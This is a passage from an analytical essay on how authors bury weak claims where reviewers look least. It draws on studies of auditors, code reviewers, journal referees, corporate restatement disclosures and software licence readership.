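AS 2301, the US standard on how auditors of public companies respond to the risk of misstatement, already requires some unpredictability in the procedures they select from year to year. Its examples include testing accounts that would otherwise go untested because of their size or low assessed risk, selecting items outside the usual criteria, and carrying out procedures unannounced. ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, has a similar requirement. Testing low-risk accounts addresses the weakness that managers in Bowlin's experiment exploited, but neither standard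 specifies how much of the work must be unpredictable.

Some kinds of unpredictability seem to deter managers better than others. *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest*, from the Smith School of Business, describes an experiment by Chen, Kelly and Salterio with 171 managers, all graduates of business programmes. The managers imagined that their division faced a less rigorous audit than the year before. They then heard from managers in other divisions about those divisions' audits, before getting a chance to manipulate their own reported profits.

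Hearing only that auditors had tested more items in other divisions didn't discourage managers from manipulation, and neither did hearing only that auditors had become more sceptical. Hearing both did discourage them, as did hearing that auditors had changed the type of evidence they collected, for example by checking managers' statements with outside parties. The change in evidence discouraged manipulation even when the new methods were unlikely to find more errors. The managers were apparently reacting to no longer knowing what the auditors would do. The company was imaginary, so the experiment measures what managers said they would do, not real fraud.

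Telling managers that their auditors think strategically can have a similar effect. In research by Sealy and Simon, as described by the University of Alabama, managers learned which of three levels of reasoning their auditors used. Auditors at the first level followed standard procedures and thought only about completing an efficient audit. At the second level, they considered how managers might manipulate the accounts, and at the third, how managers might react to the audit plan. Managers who knew their auditors reasoned at the second or third level thought detection more likely and were less inclined to commit fraud.

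However, managers who still chose fraud worked harder to conceal it. Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit "Signals" Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025) also notes that the signal may be most useful when a new audit partner takes over or when managers have little experience of the auditors. A journal that announced random checks of appendices might likewise receive fewer buried claims, but the remaining ones could be harder to find. A drop in discoveries could then mean either that authors were burying fewer claims or that they were hiding them better.

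### When auditors expect an inspection

Auditors are also reviewed. In the United States, a regulator called the PCAOB inspects a sample of audits, mostly those with a high risk of misstatement. It inspected roughly 9% of US public companies' audits in 2018, according to an estimate in Bhaskar (2019), *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* A survey cited there found that most US audit partners try to predict which of their audits the PCAOB will select.

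In Bhaskar's experiment, participants acted as auditors of two clients, one riskier than the other, for 20 rounds. Effort cost them money. Some participants also faced possible inspections, with financial and social penalties for insufficient effort. The riskier client was more likely to be inspected. Bhaskar set the payoffs so that inspections didn't change which choices would earn a participant the most.

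Inspections led participants to work harder on the riskier client but not on the safer one. They made worse decisions about the safer client than participants who faced no inspections, more often approving its accounts after receiving a strong, though imperfect, signal of a material misstatement. Bhaskar attributes this partly to anxiety about inspections, which narrowed participants' attention to the riskier client. A similar preliminary experiment gave the same results, but a supplementary one with looser limits on resources suggests that inspections worsen decisions about the safer client mainly when resources are tight.

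In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, Detzen, Gold and Wright asked 182 experienced auditors to plan their hours for an audit. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, the auditors planned about seven more hours for money owed by customers when told that an inspection of that account was likely, even though its risk of misstatement was the same. They also moved hours away from accounts that had a higher risk of misstatement but a lower risk of inspection.

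These auditors did less careful work where they expected less scrutiny, but they weren't trying to hide anything. Such carelessness can leave the same kind of weak spot as deliberate burying. Authors who know that referees seldom read appendices could likewise write them less carefully, so a high error rate there would not by itself be evidence of burying.

One possible remedy is random selection, which Bhaskar notes the PCAOB has begun to use for some audits. But Bhaskar warns that this could backfire, because auditors who feel unable to predict or prepare for an inspection may become more anxious and make even worse decisions.

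### From accounts to documents

The auditors in Bowlin's game neglected certain accounts because honest errors there were unlikely, whereas referees often neglect appendices because their conference makes reading them optional. The managers' strategy depends only on being able to predict the neglect, whatever the reason for it. The remedy might depend on the reason, though, because asking referees to imagine where an author would hide something could direct them to the appendix but won't give them time to read it.

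Unlike misstatements, many buried claims are true, which gives their authors a better excuse. Managers seem to value such excuses. *Error or Fraud?* (2020) reports experiments with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors, in which managers preferred leaving a transaction out of the accounts to recording it wrongly. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the paper, they thought an omission would look less deliberate. Auditors did judge omissions less intentional and responded to them less sceptically. Reviewers may be similarly lenient about a qualification in an appendix, which looks even more innocent than an omission because the author did disclose it.

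In a fraud-detection experiment described by the University of Illinois News Bureau, a prompt helped experienced auditors but not auditing students, who performed no better than chance. Results from students may therefore understate what professional reviewers can do with the right instructions. Luippold and Detzen and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting working auditors, but their participants had no live opponent. Bowlin's auditors faced managers who could respond, but in a simplified game with only a few choices.

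The small stakes affect the two roles differently. Bowlin's auditors knew they were playing against managers who could cheat, and they still neglected the safe-looking accounts. Referees, who usually assume that authors are honest, have even less reason to look for a buried claim. The managers' behaviour is harder to generalise because misstating an account in a game breaks no law and damages no career. The rate at which these participants cheated is therefore weak evidence of how often real authors would.

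## What human reviewers of code, papers and proposals skip

The auditors in accounting experiments had only a few accounts to check. Working reviewers of code and papers face much longer documents and skip parts of them, perhaps because a file comes last in a list or a supplement runs to 165 pages. Researchers have measured some of what these reviewers miss, but nearly all the flaws were accidental or planted by the researchers. The results show where an author could hide a weak claim, but not how often authors do so.

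### The last file in the list

The clearest evidence comes from code, because researchers have put the same error in two places and compared how often reviewers found it. A programmer usually submits changes to a shared program as a pull request, a set of edits to one or more files, which colleagues review before the changes take effect. GitHub and similar tools list the files alphabetically, and many reviewers work from the top down.

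*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) began with 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which only 26,685, about 12%, had received any review comments. Among pull requests with up to ten files, files near the top of the list attracted more comments than those further down. This held after controlling for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests, since test files tend to come late in the alphabet and attract few comments. The researchers counted only the first comment in each discussion, so a long argument about one line couldn't make a file look heavily reviewed.

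These records can't show whether position caused the difference, since files near the top might simply deserve more comments. Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short Java files. Two of the files contained a bug:

- One file set customers' discounts. Its documentation promised 10% off to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2.
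- The other set shipping costs by country. A missing "break" instruction meant that after calculating the cost for the UK, the program went on to the next rule and doubled it.

About half the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the others saw them the other way round. The researchers changed the order by renaming the files, which an author could do just as easily.

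| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The odds of detecting the discount bug were 34/22, or 1.55, when its file came first and 18/32, or 0.56, when it came last, a drop of 64%. The chance of detection fell by less. A reviewer with a 50% chance of finding the bug has odds of 1. Moving the file from first to last would cut those odds by 64% to 0.36, which is a chance of 0.36/1.36, or about 26%.

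*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) misquotes this result, describing bugs in the first file as 64% more likely to be detected than bugs in the last. The original 64% figure is a reduction in odds and applies to only one of the two bugs. Across both bugs, participants were 43% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

The difference for the shipping bug was not statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this bug took less effort to find. Many programmers check for missing break statements out of habit, but a reviewer can find the discount bug only by comparing the documentation with the code. One participant who missed it admitted not reading the documentation carefully enough. If this explanation is right, location matters most for flaws that reviewers can find only by connecting two passages, such as the exclusion rule on page 27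 of the invented tutoring paper.

However, the experiment was too small to show that position affects the two bugs differently. The odds of detecting the shipping bug were 1.44 times as high in first place as in last. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts in the table, is about 0.7 to 3.1, which includes both 1 (no effect) and 2.75, the odds ratio for the discount bug.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most evidently opened the last file, so the loss may have come from reading it less closely rather than from skipping it. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention may decline over the course of a list, or that reviewers may use up their working memory on the earlier files. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

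Reviewers seem largely unaware of the effect. After the researchers pointed out the bugs, 73% of participants denied that position had influenced whether they found the discount bug. Developers are more willing to accept the problem in general. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 64% were concerned or unsure whether the default file order might cause them to miss bugs. Reviewers who worry about file order in general are still unlikely to correct for it if they don't notice its effect on a particular review.

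The experiment probably understates how large the effect can be in a long review. All five files had between 44 and 63 lines, and the researchers deliberately avoided links between the two files with bugs. They chose five files because they expected fewer files to weaken the effect and more files to make more people give up. However, the participants were volunteers reviewing invented code that nobody would use, so they may have been less careful at the end than they would be at work.

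### Bugs that surface later

If reviewers miss more bugs in the files listed last, real projects should later have to fix more bugs in those files. Rahman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 330,343 pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 projects in five programming languages. For each file, they found the next pull request that changed it. If the description of the edit to that file included a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", they assumed that the earlier review had missed a bug.

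By this measure, reviewers had missed a bug in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in 30th position. These percentages are high partly because they leave out files that nobody changed again, so they don't measure the chance that a newly reviewed file contains a bug.

The odds of a later fix were only about 1.2 times as high in 30th position as in first, a much smaller difference than in the experiment. But even a large drop in detection can have a small effect on later fixes if most of those fixes have nothing to do with the review. Suppose 55 of 100 files will need a fix whatever the reviewers do, perhaps because they contain older bugs or the requirements change. Another 10 contain a new bug that a reviewer could catch. If reviewers catch 61% of the new bugs, about 4 survive, and 59 files need a later fix. If they catch only 36%, about 6 survive, and 61 files need one. A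 drop in detection as large as the one for the discount bug would then add only two or three percentage points to the rate of later fixes.

Reading order could also blur the pattern. In the earlier survey, only 42% of reviewers said they followed the default order, so the 30th file listed may not be the 30th one read. The measure of missed bugs is also rough, because a later change may fix a bug that was there before the review, and random errors like this tend to hide real differences.

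Alphabetical order is not random either. Rahman and colleagues note that files near the top may more often contain core code that many other files depend on, which tends to have more bugs regardless of how well anyone reviews it. That would make the effect of position look smaller than it is. In other projects, riskier code might come late in the alphabet, which would make the effect look larger. The researchers found similar results when they looked only at program code files, but they didn't control for how complex each file was or how often programmers changed it. The small difference in later fixes is therefore compatible with either a large effect of position on detection or none.

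The number of files in a pull request was more clearly associated with reviewers' attention. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by 8.7%. Eight more files cut the odds roughly in half, so a file with a 30% chance of a comment in a two-file pull request would have about a 17% chance in a ten-file one. An author could therefore try to hide a change by surrounding it with harmless edits, much as a company can hide material information among immaterial information. But large pull requests may also contain more routine edits that need no discussion, so padding one with extra files might dilute attention less than these figures suggest.

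The rate of later fixes was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, fell to 35% for those with ten, and rose back above 59% for those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context, while very large ones overload them. The dip at ten files is much larger than the difference between positions, so other differences among the projects or the changes may explain part of it.

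### Why comments don't count prevented bugs

Comments show where reviewers were active, but not how many bugs they stopped. Rahman and colleagues found that files that later needed a fix had 12% higher odds of having received a comment than other files, and 17% higher odds after adjusting for the size of the pull request. A likely explanation is that difficult code both attracts comments and contains more mistakes.

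Many comments also have nothing to do with bugs, such as objections to a variable's name, requests for an explanation or suggestions for a tidier layout. When a comment does lead the author to correct a bug, researchers have no later fix to count, so the review's successes are largely missing from the data.

The experiment deserves more weight than either set of project records, despite its size, because Fregnan and colleagues knew where the bugs were and assigned the file order at random. A pull request with forty comments on its first three files looks thoroughly reviewed even if nobody has read the tenth, so comment counts could easily mislead a team that relies on them.

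### What referees say they read

Many papers now come with separate supplementary files. According to *FAIR-SMART expands access to supplementary materials for research transparency*, 27% of the full-length articles in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, have at least one such file. The share was 40% among articles published in 2023.

*Role of supplementary material in biomedical journal articles* (Price, Schroter and colleagues) surveyed authors, referees and readers at 17 medical journals in late 2016. Of the 1,142 referees who replied, about 60% said they routinely read additional tables and figures in full. Fewer than 36% said the same of any other type of material in the survey, including study protocols, completed checklists and raw data. Between 8% and 16% ignored checklists, flow diagrams, interview transcripts and raw data, and others said that whether they read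 them depended on the manuscript.

The figure for protocols is the most relevant to buried claims. A protocol sets out what the researchers planned, so comparing it with the paper is one of the few ways to discover that they changed their main outcome after seeing the results. Respondents tended to think that protocols were more useful to referees than to readers or editors, yet most referees did not routinely read them in full. The survey didn't cover supplementary text, such as longer descriptions of methods, where the tutoring paper's exclusion rule would be.

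The real reading rates are probably lower. Only 17% of the referees Price and colleagues contacted replied, and those who take reviewing seriously may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also described their general habits rather than how they had reviewed a particular paper, and few would be eager to admit ignoring material they were supposed to check.

Almost half the authors in the survey expected referees to read all supplementary material routinely. An author who believes this and puts an awkward result in a supplement isn't burying it, even if no referee opens the file.

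Readers are unlikely to make up for what referees miss. For each type of supplementary material, no more than 27% of those surveyed routinely read all of it. Between 30% and 40% ignored checklists, flow diagrams, transcripts and raw data. One respondent seldom looked at supplements when reading for an overview, but used them to replicate research or verify findings. A buried claim might therefore go unchecked for years, until somebody has a reason to repeat the work.

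Journals give referees mixed instructions. Price and colleagues note that some state that nobody will review the supplementary material, while others say only that they won't typeset it. *Ten simple rules for writing a peer review*, a recent guide, recommends at least skimming a supplement even when a conference makes reading it optional. Skimming might reveal that an important experiment appears only in the supplement, but it is less likely to catch one sentence about excluded pupils.

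### A supplement of 165 pages

Some supplements are too long for a referee to read properly in the time available. *Use and mis-use of supplementary material in science publications* (Pop and Salzberg, 2015) describes a six-page article in *Science* on the genomes of three parasitic wasp species, with a 165-page supplement. The article mentioned only 9 of the 25 supplementary figures and 17 of the 58 supplementary tables. A single citation covered all 71 pages of supplementary text, so a referee checking a particular claim would have had to search for the relevant passage.

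*Science* required authors to refer to every supplementary item in the main text. Pop and Salzberg take the missing references as strong evidence that neither the referees nor the editors evaluated the supplement carefully. This is plausible, but a referee could have read the whole supplement and not known about the rule, or not thought it worth enforcing. The missing references are more direct evidence that the journal didn't enforce its own rule, though checking for them required no scientific expertise.

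Pop and Salzberg blame page limits for pushing methods and analyses out of the main text. They consider the wasp article typical of high-profile papers and don't accuse the researchers of hiding anything. They worry that serious errors buried in supplements could go undetected, but they don't identify any in the wasp paper.

A long supplement can hide a claim even from a referee who reads part of it. A referee who picks ten of 165 pages at random has about a 6% chance of reading any particular page. Cross-references in the main text would help the referee choose better pages, but an author who wants to bury a claim has good reason to leave out the reference to it. The omission would not stand out if the main text also left 41 other tables unmentioned.

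### Errors planted in medical papers

Surveys and page counts show what referees are likely to skip, but not what they miss. To measure that, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of medical trials. They sent the papers one at a time, over several months, to 609 referees from the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a self-teaching package, and the rest received no training.

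Referees missed most of the major errors in these deliberately damaged papers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Dropouts probably raised the later averages, because referees who reviewed only the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who continued.

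An earlier trial with 221 referees tested other remedies. Neither hiding the authors' identities nor asking referees to sign their reports changed the number of weaknesses they commented on, which averaged about two.

In the second paper, training helped referees find more major errors for a while. Those who had taught themselves found 3.14 and those who had attended the training day found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for referees without training. Six months after the training, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

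Referees caught some errors much more often than others. They most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of referees who recommended rejecting a paper had identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Referees were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. These differences may reflect what referees learn to look for as much as where the errors appeared in the paper.

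Counts of reported errors may understate what referees notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor who took part in one such experiment, said she quickly wrote a paragraph with enough criticism to get the paper rejected, then returned to other work. Nobody had asked for a complete list of errors. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their referees may also have stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper.

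Having already seen enough to reject a paper is a weaker excuse for missing a buried claim. The *BMJ* papers had so many serious errors that a referee could reject them without reading to the end, but an author who buries a claim tries to keep the main text free of obvious problems. The referee then has no early reason to reject the paper and little reason to be suspicious, and may approve it without opening the supplement.

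### Location was not the only thing that mattered

None of these trials varied where the errors were. Schroter and colleagues gave all their referees the same three papers and varied the training. The trial with 221 referees varied whether they knew the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reviews. So we can't tell from a detection rate of 30% how much an author would gain by moving an error to the supplement. A trial modelled on the code experiment could measure this by giving half the referees a paper with an error in the main text and the other half the same paper with the error in the supplement.

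The survey and the planted errors together give a rough estimate. Suppose every referee reads the main text, and a referee who reads a passage in full has a 30% chance of catching a major error in it. If 60% of referees read supplementary tables in full and the rest would miss an error there, the chance that a referee catches an error in a table is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. For a protocol, which fewer than 36% read in full, the chance is below 11%. On these assumptions, moving an error out of the main text would cut the chance that a referee catches it by a factor of about two to three, or somewhat more. The factor was nine in the invented example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The true factor could be higher than estimated here, because referees may exaggerate how much they read.

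Readers can miss a problem even when they look in the right place. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures of a published paper on stem cell treatment for heart failure. The paper contained 39 discrepancies, or statements or results that can't both be true. In one table, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the change was given as −29.3 instead of −7. Another table gave 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5% of the group.

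Readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Half of the readers were medical students, but the median number found by the others was also zero. Most readers (82%) missed even the discrepancy that was found most often. The typical reader spent about 20 minutes on the paper, and those who spent longer found slightly more.

Even though readers had been told where to look, only 30% described searching for discrepancies in both of the paper's main tables when Cole and colleagues asked them afterwards. Many had instead been comparing the two groups of patients or considering what the results meant, as people usually do when they read a table. A referee who opens page 27 of the tutoring paper might likewise read the exclusion rule to learn how the researchers processed their data, without asking how the rule affects the 12% difference.

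The detection rates from these studies aren't directly comparable. Schroter and colleagues inserted methodological errors into papers, and many experienced referees know how to look for those. The discrepancies in the stem cell paper occurred naturally, and finding them often required arithmetic. In both cases, though, most readers missed most of the problems, so getting a reviewer to open the right page isn't enough.

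A paper's result can also affect how critically referees read it. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the science editors' association EASE, describes a trial in which 210 referees at two orthopaedics journals each reviewed one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Referees found more errors in the no-difference version. They scored the positive version's methods higher, although the methods were the same, and were more likely to recommend publishing it.

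Since the errors were in the same places in both versions, location can't explain the difference. Referees may have read the disappointing version more closely, or they may have noticed the same problems in both and mentioned them less often when they liked the result. Either way, a strong headline could help protect a weak claim elsewhere in a paper. The tutoring researchers would benefit twice from leaving out the struggling pupils, because this produces the positive result, which may then make referees less critical of the methods behind it.

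### Grant panels

Many of the people who score a grant proposal may not have read all of it. A funder often assigns each proposal to two or three panel members, who study it and present it to the rest of the panel. The others may then score it largely on that presentation and the discussion that follows.

This can make a panel much less thorough than its size suggests. Suppose a panel has 20 members, and each member who reviews a proposal has a 7% chance of catching a certain flaw in its appendix, as in the earlier worked example. If all 20 reviewed it independently, the chance that at least one would catch the flaw would be 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. If only three did, it would be about 20%. The other 17 can question what the three present, but they are unlikely to ask about an appendix that nobody has mentioned.

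The calculation depends on how much the other panel members read for themselves, and none of the journal surveys or trials measured that. Studies of journal referees are a poor substitute, since most referees write their reports alone and don't have to rely on a colleague's summary. Most of the ten training studies that Cochrane found were about journals, and only two included grant reviewers. There is therefore much less evidence of neglected sections in grant proposals than in code or papers. Researchers could get better evidence by using reading logs or eye tracking to compare the pages that assigned reviewers read with those that the rest of the panel read.

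## Records of company filings and contracts

None of the trials with medical referees moved an error from the main text to the supplement to see what difference it made. Company disclosures allow a rough version of that comparison, because some companies announce bad news in a headline while others put the same kind of news in a footnote, and researchers can use share prices to see how quickly investors react. But each company chooses where to put the news, so researchers have to work out whether it was hiding the news or had less to report.

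### Restatements in headlines and footnotes

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. *Stealth Disclosure of Accounting Restatements* (Files, Swanson and Tse, 2009) sorted restatement announcements by prominence. Some companies mentioned the restatement in a press release headline. Others wrote a headline about earnings and discussed the restatement in the body. Most of the rest just changed the earlier figures in an earnings release and explained why in a short footnote. According to Bansal's report on the study, the final sample had 381 companies with restatements over serious irregularities between January 1997 and June 2002.

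| Where the restatement appeared | Companies | Average return over 3 days | Average return over 20 days | Companies sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 157 | −8.3% | −7.9% | 27% |
| Body | 189 | −4.0% | −6.4% | 16% |
| Footnote | 35 | −1.5% | −3.2% | 0% |

Over three days, companies that used the headline lost 4.3 percentage points more than those that used the body. After 20 days the gap had shrunk to 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant. The gap between headline and footnote shrank less, from 6.8 points to 4.7.

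Investors seem to have caught up by rereading the original announcement. Shares drifted down by another 3.7% at companies with no further news during the 20 days, but showed no significant drift at companies with further news. Most of the drift occurred at companies followed by three or more analysts, so professional readers probably did much of the rereading.

Low prominence may have had a more lasting effect on lawsuits. Files and colleagues estimate that moving a restatement down one level cuts the odds of a lawsuit by about half. Starting from 27%, that gives a chance of about 16%, which is the rate for companies that put the restatement in the body. Halving the odds again gives about 8%, or three lawsuits among the 35 companies that used a footnote. None of those companies was sued, which may be partly luck. Bansal reports that a prominent announcement causes a larger fall in the share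 price and makes it easier to link the fall to what managers did. Shareholders have a weaker case when the price falls slowly over four weeks.

### Did the footnotes hide anything important?

Companies may have used footnotes for less serious restatements, and that alone could produce the three-day results. Suppose a serious restatement lowers a company's share price by 10% and a minor one lowers it by 1%, regardless of where the restatement appears. If 80% of the restatements in headlines are serious, along with a third of those in the body and 5% of those in footnotes, the average falls are 8.2% for headlines, 4% for the body and about 1.5% for footnotes.

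Selection explains the later drift less easily. If investors had understood every announcement immediately, shares in the body and footnote groups should not have kept falling while those in the headline group recovered slightly. The drift is therefore better evidence that low prominence delayed investors' reaction than the three-day returns are. After Files and colleagues controlled for how serious each misstatement was, prominence still predicted returns over three days but not over 20, which also suggests a delay.

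Some quiet restatements are minor. *Do stealth restatements convey material information?* compares restatements disclosed only in an annual or quarterly report with those announced on Form 8-K, which US public companies must file soon after a major event. The quiet restatements were more likely to leave net income unchanged and less likely to involve an investigation by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Share prices didn't react to them when the reports came out or during the next 22 trading days. Many of them probably weren't material, and so weren't buried claims.

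The rules have also changed since the period that Files and colleagues studied. Chung and Cohen (2019), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, explain that since 2004 companies have had to use Form 8-K to disclose any error that means investors should no longer rely on the earlier accounts. But the criteria for such errors are unclear, so companies have room to decide that an error doesn't meet them and disclose it less visibly.

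### Inferring intent

Executives rarely admit to hiding bad news, so researchers test whether companies hide it more often when executives have more to gain, such as when their pay depends on the share price. According to the American Accounting Association, Hogan and Jonas analysed nearly 1,200 restatements and found that the more top executives' pay depended on the share price, the more likely the company was to use a low-prominence disclosure.

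Changes in the law offer another test. In 2005 the Supreme Court required shareholders who sue over misleading statements to show that the statements caused their losses. A company can make this harder to prove by releasing bad news alongside other announcements, so that it is unclear which one moved the share price. Furchtgott and Partnoy (2012), in *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk*, examined restatements and filings by more than 1,600 companies between 2003 and 2009 and found evidence that some managers bundled news this way in response to the ruling.

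Neither test observes intent directly. Companies that pay executives largely in shares may differ from others in size or complexity, which could also affect how they disclose errors. A court ruling is a cleaner test because it changes the incentives of many companies at once, but the SEC had introduced its new rule on restatements only a year earlier, and that could also have affected disclosure. The argument for intent is strongest when several incentives favor the same behavior and no single innocent explanation accounts for all the patterns.

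### Distracting press releases and plain headlines

A company that can't avoid a prominent filing can try to draw attention elsewhere. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Companies Distract Investors When Disclosing Bad News* (2022), Rawson, Twedt and Watkins describe their study of 49,652 Form 8-K filings about matters other than earnings, all from companies that issued a press release the same day. In a third of cases, the press release was about something else. Companies with bad news in the filing were 7% more likely to issue a press release with unrelated good news than companies whose filings were positive or neutral.

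That difference is small, because if 33 in 100 companies would issue such a press release anyway, a 7% relative increase adds about two. But managers were more likely to use the tactic when insiders were about to sell shares, and so had more to gain from keeping the price up. Rawson and colleagues also found that fear of lawsuits didn't explain it.

Issuing an unrelated press release seems to distract investors from bad news, at least for a while. When a company did this, investors downloaded the bad-news filing fewer times and the company's share price took longer to adjust. This resembles Luippold's experiment, in which management pointed auditors towards accounts that contained no errors. In both cases, the author leaves the unfavourable item in place and draws attention away from it by adding something elsewhere.

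Companies can use layout for a similar purpose. Tippie College of Business' *Professor Scott Asay's research unveils formatting tricks in earnings disclosures* (2025) describes a working paper on companies whose results changed markedly between 2022 and 2023. When results were good, companies used headlines, bullet points and bold type to highlight revenue and profit. When results were poor, they wrote longer passages and used bullet points for non-numerical information.

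The American telecoms company AT&T, for example, announced a profit in 2023 with a headline full of figures, a subheading that praised its strategy, and plenty of bold type. It had announced a loss in 2022 with no bold type, no subheading, and a headline that said only that it was reporting its results. That announcement opened with subscriber growth and put the disappointing revenue and earnings at the bottom of the page. Asay doubts that such formatting has more than a short-term effect, because analysts and journalists eventually work through the figures.

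### Managers who hide news without success

*Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?* (2016) also finds that managers try to exploit inattention, based on Form 8-K filings from 2005 to 2013. Managers tended to report bad news after trading hours, especially at public companies, where they face more pressure from the stock market. Public companies were also more likely to bundle bad news with good. But the paper finds no benefit to managers, because share prices showed no sign that investors had overlooked the bad news.

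In IR Impact's *Is there a good way to bury bad news?*, Dan Segal, who co-wrote the study, suggests that managers keep burying bad news, even though it doesn't work, because they never see what would have happened if they had announced it openly. If he is right, the fact that authors bury claims doesn't show that burying works, since they may be mistaken about their readers.

The evidence on timing is inconsistent, however. IR Impact's *Friday* (2014) reports research finding that earnings announcements received fewer news stories and downloads when they came after trading hours or on days when many other companies were reporting. Analysts were also slower to update their forecasts. Fridays, despite their reputation, were not a good time to hide bad news.

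The SEC's filing schedule may explain some of the disagreement. *Timing Complex News to Target Attention* (Cuñat and Groen-Xu, 2023) explains that filings accepted by 5:30 pm go online almost immediately, which gives investors about 16 hours to read them before the stock market opens. Later filings, about 270 on an average day, all appear at 6 am the next morning, which leaves investors three and a half hours. Filings just before the cutoff received an average of 19 more downloads in their first 24 hours online than those just after it. A study that treats the evening as a single period therefore combines times of high and low attention, and could miss a real effect in the later part.

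Cuñat and Groen-Xu also found that companies tend to file their most complex news when investors have the most time to read it. Filings made just before 5:30 pm were about 1,000 words longer than those made just after, covered more topics and were harder to read. A company that wanted to hide complex news could have waited a few minutes. Share prices also settled faster after the earlier filings, despite their complexity.

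This is good evidence that many companies want investors to understand them, but complex news is not necessarily bad news. A company could help investors understand its long filings and still hide one damaging fact. Cuñat and Groen-Xu note that a company with a reputation for openness can hide things more easily.

### When order informs readers

Readers can also infer what an author thinks is important from the order of a document. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Investors Influenced by the Order of Information in Earnings Press Releases?*, Cheng, Roulstone and Van Buskirk describe how they scored each sentence of companies' earnings releases as positive or negative. They then compared the tone of the opening with that of the whole release to study order separately from the overall amount of good and bad news.

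Cheng and colleagues tested several signs of opportunism and found no evidence that managers used order to mislead. On average the opening of a release was more positive than the rest, as one would expect if managers put a favourable spin on results, but positive material was more concentrated at the start when companies had good news or when investors had been too pessimistic about future earnings. Share prices responded more favourably to releases with a positive opening and then tended to keep moving in the same direction, so investors had, if anything, given the order too little weight.

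These results conflict with Asay's less than they first appear to, because both studies found that companies emphasise good news more when they have more of it. Asay regards the plain layout of a bad quarter as an attempt to obscure it, but an experienced reader can treat the plainness as a warning, as would Milgrom's sensible buyer, who assumes the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out. A hurried reader might miss the warning. Average tone is also an imprecise measure, because a release could follow an honest order overall and still have one material fact at the bottom.

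In *Voluntary Disclosure Through the Prominence of Risk Factors in the 10-K*, Chin, Liu and Moffitt (2026) found that US companies tend to put more serious risks nearer the top of the risk lists in their annual reports. Readers often complain that these lists are long and full of standard wording, which would make it easy to hide a serious risk in them. When credit risk or goodwill risk (the risk that an acquired business loses value) was more prominent, the company was more likely to suffer a credit downgrade, a bankruptcy or a write-down. Position helped predict these outcomes even after allowing for the text and other common measures of risk.

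Investors do not depend entirely on what companies choose to emphasise. Rice Business' *Companies Talk More Clearly When Business Is Booming* describes research by Li, Ramesh, Shen and Wu on how share prices come to reflect a year's news. Voluntary press releases accounted for 27% of this process in good years but only 3% in bad ones, although companies issued about as many of them. The share from annual and quarterly reports, which the SEC requires, rose from 7% in good years to 17% in bad ones, and investors apparently did more of their own research.

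Slow reading does less harm in markets than in peer review. If investors miss a footnote, an analyst can find it two weeks later and the price will adjust. A referee usually judges a paper only once. A delay of 20 days, which does the market little harm in the long run, could be long enough for a journal to accept a paper.

### Contracts that almost nobody opens

Consumers rarely look at contracts. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) tracked the web browsing of 45,091 households for a month. The households made 120,545 visits to companies that sold software online and opened the licence agreement in only 55 of them, or about one in 2,200. Half of those who opened it left the page within 29 seconds, although the average licence takes eight to ten minutes to read.

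The sample included only companies that made reading the licence optional, and it dates from January 2007. The count also misses buyers who learned about the terms another way. But even among visitors who began to pay, at most about two in 1,000 opened the licence. The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers a slightly larger sample of 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies.

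Bakos and colleagues show that people who read software licences are too rare to protect other buyers by refusing unfair terms. Economists have often argued that a few careful readers would be enough, because a seller who writes unfair terms will lose their business. Suppose 1,000 people want to buy a $50 program, and fairer terms would cost the seller 20% of the price, roughly what Bakos and colleagues estimate for a year of maintenance and support. The fairer terms would cost $10,000 in total, while the seller would lose only $100 in sales if two of the 1,000 read the licence and refused to buy. It would take 200 such readers, a fifth of all buyers, to make the fairer terms worthwhile.

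Low readership lets sellers bury terms in a licence, but it doesn't show that they do. A company might write the same licence if everyone read it, and concern for its reputation may keep it from including outrageous terms.

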